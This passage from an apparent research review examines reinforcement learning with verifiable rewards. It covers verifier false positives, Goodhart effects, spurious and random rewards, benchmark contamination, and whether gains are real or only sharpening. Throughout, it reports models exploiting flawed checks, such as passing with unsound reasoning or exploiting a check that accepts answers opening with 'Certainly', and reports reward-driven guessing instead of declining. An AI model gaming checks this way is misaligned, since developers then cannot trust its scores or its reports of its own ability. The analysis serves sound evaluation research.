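A check that compares a final answer with a known one avoids some of these problems. It has no learned preferences, such as one for long answers, that could become misleading far from its training data. If the answer is 42, a correctly working check rejects 41 however much the model has changed. An output that passes also can't score higher by being longer or more confident. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many developers use only 0 and 1 as rewards for this reason. We therefore shouldn't expect Gao and colleagues' curves to apply unchanged to RLVR.

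But developers want more than a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, an output that the check accepts but should have rejected. Fodor raised the same objection to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with numerical answers. The objection is weaker when a guess is very unlikely to be right, as with many problems whose answer is a large, specific number, and much more serious for yes-or-no questions.

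Checks also make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting programs that fail on untested cases.

How much such mistakes matter depends mostly on whether training can exploit them. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the check accepts a wrong output and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong outputs shrinks from 1 to

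$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

As long as J is positive, training should still improve the model, only more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula isn't reliable for every model. An error that always favours the same kind of output is more dangerous, because it doesn't average out and the model can learn to produce that kind of output.

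### What filtering does on easy and hard problems

The same training can produce both a real improvement and an inflated score. Suppose that on easy problems, 20% of a model's outputs are sound solutions and 5% are unsound solutions that pass the check. On hard problems, the figures are 1% and 4%. The developers sample many outputs, discard those that fail the check, and train the model until it reproduces the remaining mixture exactly.

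| | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | 20% | 80% | 1% | 20% |
| Unsound, passes | 5% | 20% | 4% | 80% |
| Fails | 75% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| **Score** | **25%** | **100%** | **5%** | **100%** |

If s is the share of initial solutions that are sound and u is the share that are unsound but pass, the share of sound solutions after training is s/(s + u). This is 20/25, or 80%, on easy problems and 1/5, or 20%, on hard problems.

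Ability rises on both easy and hard problems, and twentyfold on the hard ones, so the gain is not wholly an artefact. But the score exaggerates it. On easy problems the score rises by 75 points and soundness by 60, so four fifths of the gain is real. On hard problems the score rises by 95 points and soundness by only 19, so one fifth is real. The gap between score and soundness grows from 5 points to 20 on easy problems and from 4 to 80 on hard ones. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model had mastered both sets equally well.

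The overstatement grows with difficulty if sound solutions become rare much faster than unsound passes do. This assumption is plausible because a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time however hard the question is, and subtle errors are harder to catch in difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy as judges on hard items. If unsound passes became rare at the same rate as sound solutions, the real share of the gain would be the same at every level of difficulty.

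Filtering creates no new solutions here, so this is an example of sharpening, with the unsound solutions sharpened along with the sound ones.

One experiment suggests that weak tests can raise a model's training score without a matching gain in ability. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, changing only the tests that decided the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred per task. The smaller set inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On tasks outside the training set, which Zhang scored with the larger set, the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart, and both had improved on the base model.

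Zhang also found that the rate of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat during training and that untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs. Both findings are more consistent with training selecting among outputs the models already produced than with the models learning to exploit the tests. About half of the accepted programs that failed the larger set of tests were wrong, and the rest failed because of quirks in those tests. Results were broadly similar for two other small models, but training lasted only 400 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs on large models.

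### Catastrophic Goodhart and rewards of 0 or 1

Gao and colleagues found a gradual decline. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether optimisation could instead produce an enormous reward and no improvement at all, even if developers keep the model close to its starting point. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true usefulness and X is error, and the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

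$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Suppose a reward model gives a score above 1,000 to a few strange outputs. If the model produces such outputs once in every hundred responses, its average reward rises by about 10, although the other ninety-nine responses are no better than before. With outputs that score above a million, one response in 100,000 is enough for the same gain. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the starting model already produces such outputs often enough that this increase adds little KL divergence, and the added divergence goes to zero as the scores become more extreme. So for any target reward, some policy reaches it with almost no divergence from the starting model and no gain in true usefulness. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

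By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, reducing the KL penalty makes true usefulness grow without bound. The scores looked light-tailed in the two open reward models they tested, which leaves the fall that Gao and colleagues saw unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and usefulness are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse.

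A 0-or-1 reward can't meet the heavy-tail condition, because the probability of a reward above 1 is zero and the expression in the definition therefore goes to zero instead of infinity. Any reward over a finite set of outputs has an upper limit, so Kwa and colleagues also count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. A 0-or-1 reward fails this looser definition too, since its largest value is 1. Kwa and colleagues also say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A few extreme outputs can't lift the average of a 0-or-1 reward, so raising a pass rate from 25% to 100% requires changing what the model does in at least 75% of its attempts.

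Their reassuring theorem doesn't apply to a 0-or-1 reward either. If V is also 0 or 1, usefulness has an upper limit, and the error can't be independent of it because the check can wrongly accept only unsound solutions and wrongly reject only sound ones. A binary reward therefore rules out the heavy-tail problem but not ordinary failures. The heavy-tail problem could also return if developers reward something open-ended, such as how many times faster a program runs. They could cap such a reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can distort the goal. For example, capped rewards give a stock-trading system no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

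### Overstatement, stalling and decline

When a proxy's score goes up, it can be misleading to three different degrees.

The score may rise **more than the ability it is meant to measure**, as in the filtering example. The model has still improved, and the developers' main mistake would be to overestimate by how much.

The ability may stop improving while the score keeps rising. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this the weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the check for some arithmetic tasks accept any answer opening with "Certainly". Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, while a model trained with a sound check reached 85.6%.

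Finally, the target may **fall**, which is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form. When the flawed check accepted answers containing the word "python" instead, accuracy ended at 0.6%. Filtering alone cannot cause a fall, because s/(s + u) is at least as large as s. Training must also change the mixture of accepted outputs, so that unsound ones replace sound ones. Suppose half of a model's outputs pass and half of those are sound, so that 25% of all outputs are sound. If the pass rate rises to 60% but only 30% of passes are sound, the share of all outputs that are sound drops to 18%.

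Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the general condition. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passes that are unsound, with dots for rates of change. The share of correct outputs falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is what the model loses as the mixture gets worse, and the right side is what it gains from passing more often. Unsound outputs contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so a bad mixture tends to get worse. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout the recorded period when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when q started at 0.5. These thresholds may not hold for a real language model.

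They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which correct answers and copied hints were equally common. After 20 rounds, it passed the check 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. The set-up was artificial and the check had a large hole, so the result shows that a collapse is possible but not how often one happens.

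A developer watching only the score would see it rise in all three cases. Moya and colleagues proved that more detailed logs wouldn't help tell the cases apart, because a complete record of the prompts, outputs, verdicts and weight updates looks the same whether or not some of the accepted outputs are wrong. The developer needs separate information about correctness. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted outputs and used the results to correct the training, the digit model's accuracy reached 95.2%. An audit is quick when a program can check every digit, but an expert may need hours to check a long mathematical derivation.

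## How much of the reported gain comes from how it was measured?

Researchers usually report the effect of RLVR as two scores, one from before training and one from after. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that three faults often inflate the difference. The trained model may get more attempts, it may answer questions that the earlier model declined, or it may have seen the test problems before. Other researchers have added two more faults: tests with too few problems and starting scores that are too low.

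### Unequal attempts and unequal settings

Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a paper reports pass@k for the trained model but gives the base model far fewer attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It would solve 30% of the problems with one attempt (pass@1) and 83% with five (pass@5), so comparing the two would show a 53-point gain even though the model hasn't changed. Averaging over many attempts is harmless by comparison, because it gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 and no extra credit for the best attempt.

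Tu and colleagues checked published scores by retesting several open models with one verifier, one family of prompts and 32 outputs per problem. Of the 14 scores they compared with published ones, eight were lower and six were higher, and the average drop was 2.2 points. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition exam that most papers in this field use, six of seven scores fell, and the average drop was 5.2 points. Some of the original papers used different metrics or settings, so Tu and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence that scores are sensitive to the set-up. They don't claim that every drop means the published score was exaggerated.

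A lower retest score for the trained model doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain, because the starting model's score may also have been wrong. Three of the retested models were trained from the same starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 31.2% in the retest, so their gains can be compared directly.

| Model | Published score, AIME 2024 | Retested score | Gain over starting model in the retest |
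|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | −0.2 points |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | +0.3 points |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | +7.4 points |

For Open-RS3 and STILL-3 the gain disappears. DeepScaleR keeps one, even though its own score also fell.

### What thirty problems can show

On a 30-problem exam, one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score from run to run would be √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. Real scores vary less because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The difference between two such models, each tested once, then has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so an apparent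 gain of seven points could easily be luck.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine open models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, running each 20 times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computing cluster changed one model's score by 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

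They then retested published models under standard conditions, and their results agree with those of Tu and colleagues where the two overlap. Of the models trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, showed no statistically significant improvement.

Repeated runs don't make up for having only 30 problems, so it is useful to check the gains on a later exam. LIMR scored 10.0 points above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on AIME 2024, but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, trained from the same base, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such results as a sign of overfitting to the older exam. I'm less sure about some of their other examples. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on the 2024 exam and 4.7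 on the 2025 exam, but the difference between those gains is only about one standard error, even with ten runs each. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both.

### Answering instead of declining

A model can also raise its score by guessing more. RLVR encourages this, because a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, which is never worse than declining. The group comparison in GRPO strengthens the effect. If one of eight outputs is a lucky guess and the rest decline, training makes the guess more likely and the refusals less likely.

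Developers could change this by charging for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs c, guessing pays only when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 1, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Under the usual 0-or-1 reward, c is zero.

Tu and colleagues call the resulting rise in answered questions "attempt inflation" and measured it on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared accuracy on the questions that all the models under comparison attempted. They also measured calibration error, which is ideally zero. To compute it, testers group answers by the model's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

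| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters answered almost every question, but they were no more accurate than the ordinary model on the questions it also answered. Answering more questions can raise a model's overall score even if its accuracy on the questions it already answered stays the same. Suppose a model attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 68 (17%) right. After training, it attempts all 1,000, still gets 68 of the original 400 right, and gets 5% of the other 600 right. Its overall score rises from 6.8% to 9.8%, an apparent improvement of more than 40%, while its wrong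 answers rise from 332 to 902.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. The number of unanswered questions fell by nearly the same amount in the distilled model, which only imitated R1, as in the model trained with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues accept that the problem is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

DeepSeek's larger models differed in more than the number of questions they attempted. R1 answered more questions than V3, but it was also 7.1 points more accurate on the questions both answered and had a much lower calibration error. If both models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was about 77% for V3 and 66% for R1, which would mean R1 was more accurate despite being less confident. But R1's accuracy on the questions V3 had skipped was modest, and one pair of models isn't enough to show whether the gain was real here because of size or some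 other difference in training.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information, where the right response is to decline to answer. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. The effect appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most heavily, and using larger models helped little.

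*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models can distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, although they often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. It also proposes a method that makes them decline more often. If models can already tell the difference, changing the rewards or prompts might restore much of their ability to decline. All these measurements are on models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't settle whether the flagship models of late 2026 have regained that ability.

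Headline accuracy scores can miss declines in other abilities. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which models follow formatting instructions less reliably as their chains of thought get longer. They also cite a test with 58 unfamiliar constraints on which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved precise instruction-following, so the decline seems to depend on what developers reward.

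### Gains from a coin toss

If a training run improves a model because the reward identifies correct answers, replacing the reward with noise should remove the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

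| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer placed in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. This result hardly extends beyond Qwen models. OLMo2-7B, an open model from another developer, improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

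Shao and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, typically 20% of its old value in either direction. Beyond that limit, the only updates that take effect are those that push the probability back towards its old value. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68 and be pushed back up, but it can never exceed its upper limit of 1.02 and be pushed back down. Random rewards cancel out between the limits, so the result is a slight bias in favour of tokens that were already very likely. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such bias.

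This bias could, for example, strengthen Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. After training with random or wrong rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and writing code every time would have added 11.5. On that assumption, the increase in code explains at most about half of the gain from coin-toss rewards.

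### A starting score that was too low

Much of the remaining gain may come from the base model's low starting score of 49.4% in Shao's set-up. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model on the same problems. Shao's trained models reached 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. This calculation is rough because it combines results from two set-ups, and the trained models might also score higher in Hochlehnert's. But it suggests that about half of the gain from correct rewards, and most of the gain from random ones, came from the base model performing below its ability.

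Direct evidence shows that the starting score was easy to raise. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding a single worked example to the prompt lifted Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 without any training. Without the example, the model kept repeating itself at the end of about 20% of its responses, which can stop a scorer from finding the answer. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper from the same group as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

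Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example paper. Most of them reported scores for the untrained model that were well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested version of the model it started from. They concede that some of their comparisons aren't fully fair, because the starting model was given worked examples and the trained model wasn't. Still, adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, and a method meant to improve reasoning should at least do better than that.

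### Problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues propose instead that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the beginning of each problem and asked them to continue. One MATH-500 problem opens "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words alone, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which asks about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same opening, Llama3.1-8B invented a different question.

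The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing part word for word when it saw the first 60% of a problem.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen can fill in missing text from the older tests but not from those published after its training, which is hard to explain without contamination. Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, including in the newer Qwen3 models, though their figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was lower, at 41.2%. They also tried the models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to check whether Qwen was just better at completing text in general, and it had no consistent advantage over Llama. The probe still misses some contamination, because a model that has seen a reworded version of a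 problem may be unable to recite the original.

Memorisation should raise the scores of both the base model and the trained model, because both were exposed to the same problems. Contamination therefore inflates the training gain only if training makes memorised answers easier to bring out. Wu and colleagues argue that this happened with Qwen. In their account, Qwen already gave the memorised answers a high probability but was bad at formatting them correctly. Training with random rewards improved the formatting, and clipping favoured the answers that were already likely.

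To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

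The experiment shows that a model can learn something from correct rewards on uncontaminated problems. It is weaker evidence that contamination caused the earlier gains, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways too. For example, Qwen's habit of writing code and its knowledge of standard methods are of little use in long arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also replaced the 0-or-1 reward with one that gives partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got the long decimals exactly right.

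### Is memorisation the whole explanation?

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers that appear to switch models from reasoning to recalling memorised answers after training with random rewards. However, it classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that the new correct answers came from memory, which is the point in dispute.

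*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe another view, in which the bias from clipping is too small to matter and stronger models of any family do better under random rewards. A strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reward fewer of them. Gupta and Joshi call the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

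The best evidence against a pure memorisation account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. In one experiment, they gave two of these versions the same outputs with the same random rewards. One version was from the end of general training, and the other was from slightly later, just after the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused data.

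When both models trained on outputs from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Output quality can't explain the difference because the outputs were the same, and neither model could have memorised the test problems. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that the later version already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that training can help bring them out even when the reward doesn't indicate which answers are correct.

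Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised the model's accuracy on the real test from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%, so the improvement depends on the prompt's content as well as on the model.

The best runs make these results look stronger than they are. With outputs from the earlier version, the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, nearly all of it from that run. The other 15 runs averaged a gain of about 0.4 points. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which random rewards were supposed to keep out. The 13.7-point average is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a single run. The selected training data may also have contained similar word problems, which would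 make the ability familiar even though the test problems were new.

Contamination and unused ability can both contribute to a reported gain. In either case, if noise produces most of an improvement, the improvement is weak evidence of what correct rewards taught the model. On AIME 2025, which Qwen had not seen, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

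### Tests that reject correct answers

Some measurement errors make scores understate a model's ability. In 2026, for example, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software, and found tests that reject correct solutions.

A scorer that rejects correct answers can either shrink or inflate a measured gain. Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the scorer rejects 10% of correct answers both before and after training. The measured scores are 36% and 54%, so the gain shrinks from 20 points to 18. But if the scorer rejects 14% of the base model's correct answers because of untidy formatting, and only 2% of the trained model's, the scores are 34.4% and 58.8%. The gain grows to 24.4 points, although both scores are too low. Contamination could have a similar effect in coding, because a model that saw the original fix during training is more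 likely to supply a detail that the tests require but the task never mentions.

### Gains that remain

Several gains are too large, or appear on problems too new, for these faults to explain them. Tu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 with its reasoning mode off and on, averaging each score over 32 attempts per problem. The score rose from 20.2% to 66.5%, while the typical output grew from about 6,200 tokens to 18,300. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because both modes use the same weights and the corresponding base model could barely answer any AIME 2025 problem when given only part of the question. The model may also be unusually weak with reasoning off, but that weakness would have to be very large to explain the whole 46-point gap.

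Reinforcement learning alone has produced smaller but still solid gains. DeepScaleR improved on AIME 2025 by 6.5 points in tests by Tu and colleagues and by 8.0 points in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Open Reasoner Zero scored 15.7% on the same exam, up from 0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model it was trained from. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored 7.3%, so better formatting and instruction-following probably don't account for all of that gain.

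The gains from training on worked solutions from larger reasoning models held up even better in Hochlehnert's tests. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model it started from. OpenThinker learned its chains of thought by imitation, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of learning to reason at length than for reinforcement learning in particular.

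Tu and colleagues argue that RLVR works and is ready for use wherever answers can be checked, but that claims that it improves reasoning should remain provisional until they pass a few controls. They ask for equal numbers of attempts, at least three random seeds, figures for unanswered questions and calibration, and at least one test set with no sign of contamination. Outsiders can apply some of these controls to closed models, for example by using new problems and counting refusals.

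## Does reinforcement learning teach new skills or make existing ones more reliable?

When gains from RLVR remain after careful measurement, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, which is called sharpening. Much of the debate goes back to Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts at each problem.

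### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared trained models, mostly ones that other groups had released, with the models they started from.

| Subject | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, distilled R1 14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
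| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, usually drawing 128 outputs per problem on the easier mathematics tests and 1,024 on the two competition exams, AMC and AIME. Both models got the same number of attempts, which avoids the mismatch described in the previous section.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, many of them about physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger training recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, gave a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at low k, but that lead also disappeared as k increased. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

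A test with two problems, A and B, is enough to produce a crossing. Suppose the base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base, problem A | Base, problem B | Base average | Trained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

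The base model moves ahead at the fourteenth attempt. Training can easily have this effect. In a group of eight outputs, the base model solves A at least once 57% of the time and B only 15% of the time, so most of the updates come from A. The model uses the same weights for both problems, so strengthening an approach that works on A can make it less likely to use the one that works on B. Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on Minerva changed in this way. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, fewer were at 10% or 20%, and more were at exactly zero.

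A model with a measured success rate of zero may still be able to solve the problem. If the trained model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving B on each attempt, it would have a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. In this literature, "unsolvable" always means not solved within some number of attempts.

The base model doesn't always overtake the trained model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms and gave each model 256 attempts per problem. On MATH-500, all six trained versions finished slightly above the base model, solving 96.4% to 97.4% of problems against its 96.2%. On new problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection, three finished slightly above the base model and three finished up to about two points below it.

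### Were the solutions already there?

If RLVR only sharpens, the base model should be able to solve every problem the trained model solves. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had missed. The samples are small, but the results fit the sharpening account well.

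Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{p_t}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution, and pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading the problem and the tokens before it. For two AIME problems, the trained model's outputs were about as predictable under the base model as the most predictable of the base model's own outputs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens, which can hide a single rare but decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a token with a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity by only 0.7% compared with a token that was certain, but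 it makes the whole solution a thousand times less likely.

The manual checks described in the first section found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes, though "sound" was a slightly generous label. One of the correct solutions that Yue and colleagues print, from Qwen2.5-7B, answers an AIME question about what 900 residents own. The method is right, but the model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, later subtracts 805 instead of 905, and reaches the correct answer because the two mistakes cancel.

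By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by training it to imitate R1's chains of thought, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. A model of this size can therefore learn by imitation to produce solutions that its base model rarely or never finds. R1 itself was trained with RLVR, but it started from a much larger base model, so the comparison can't show whether those solutions originally came from RLVR or from the larger base model.

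### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer however the model reached it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an output as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times, and they reported results under a lenient rule (one favourable verdict is enough), a majority rule and a strict rule (every verdict must be favourable).

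On ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew. On the stricter measure, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which is newer than the base model. The models differed much less on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few tries to find a sound solution. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attributed to a mismatch with DAPO's training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

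They also offer a proof that RLVR favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. Let p be the share of outputs with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage (the reward after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread σ) is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning},\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

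With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.42 and −0.16, so training makes sound reasoning more common on average. But when Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO training, the model was answering most of the easier training questions almost perfectly after 180 steps, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning behind them. The proof also applies only if the model already writes some sound solutions, so it doesn't show whether training can produce a new kind of reasoning.

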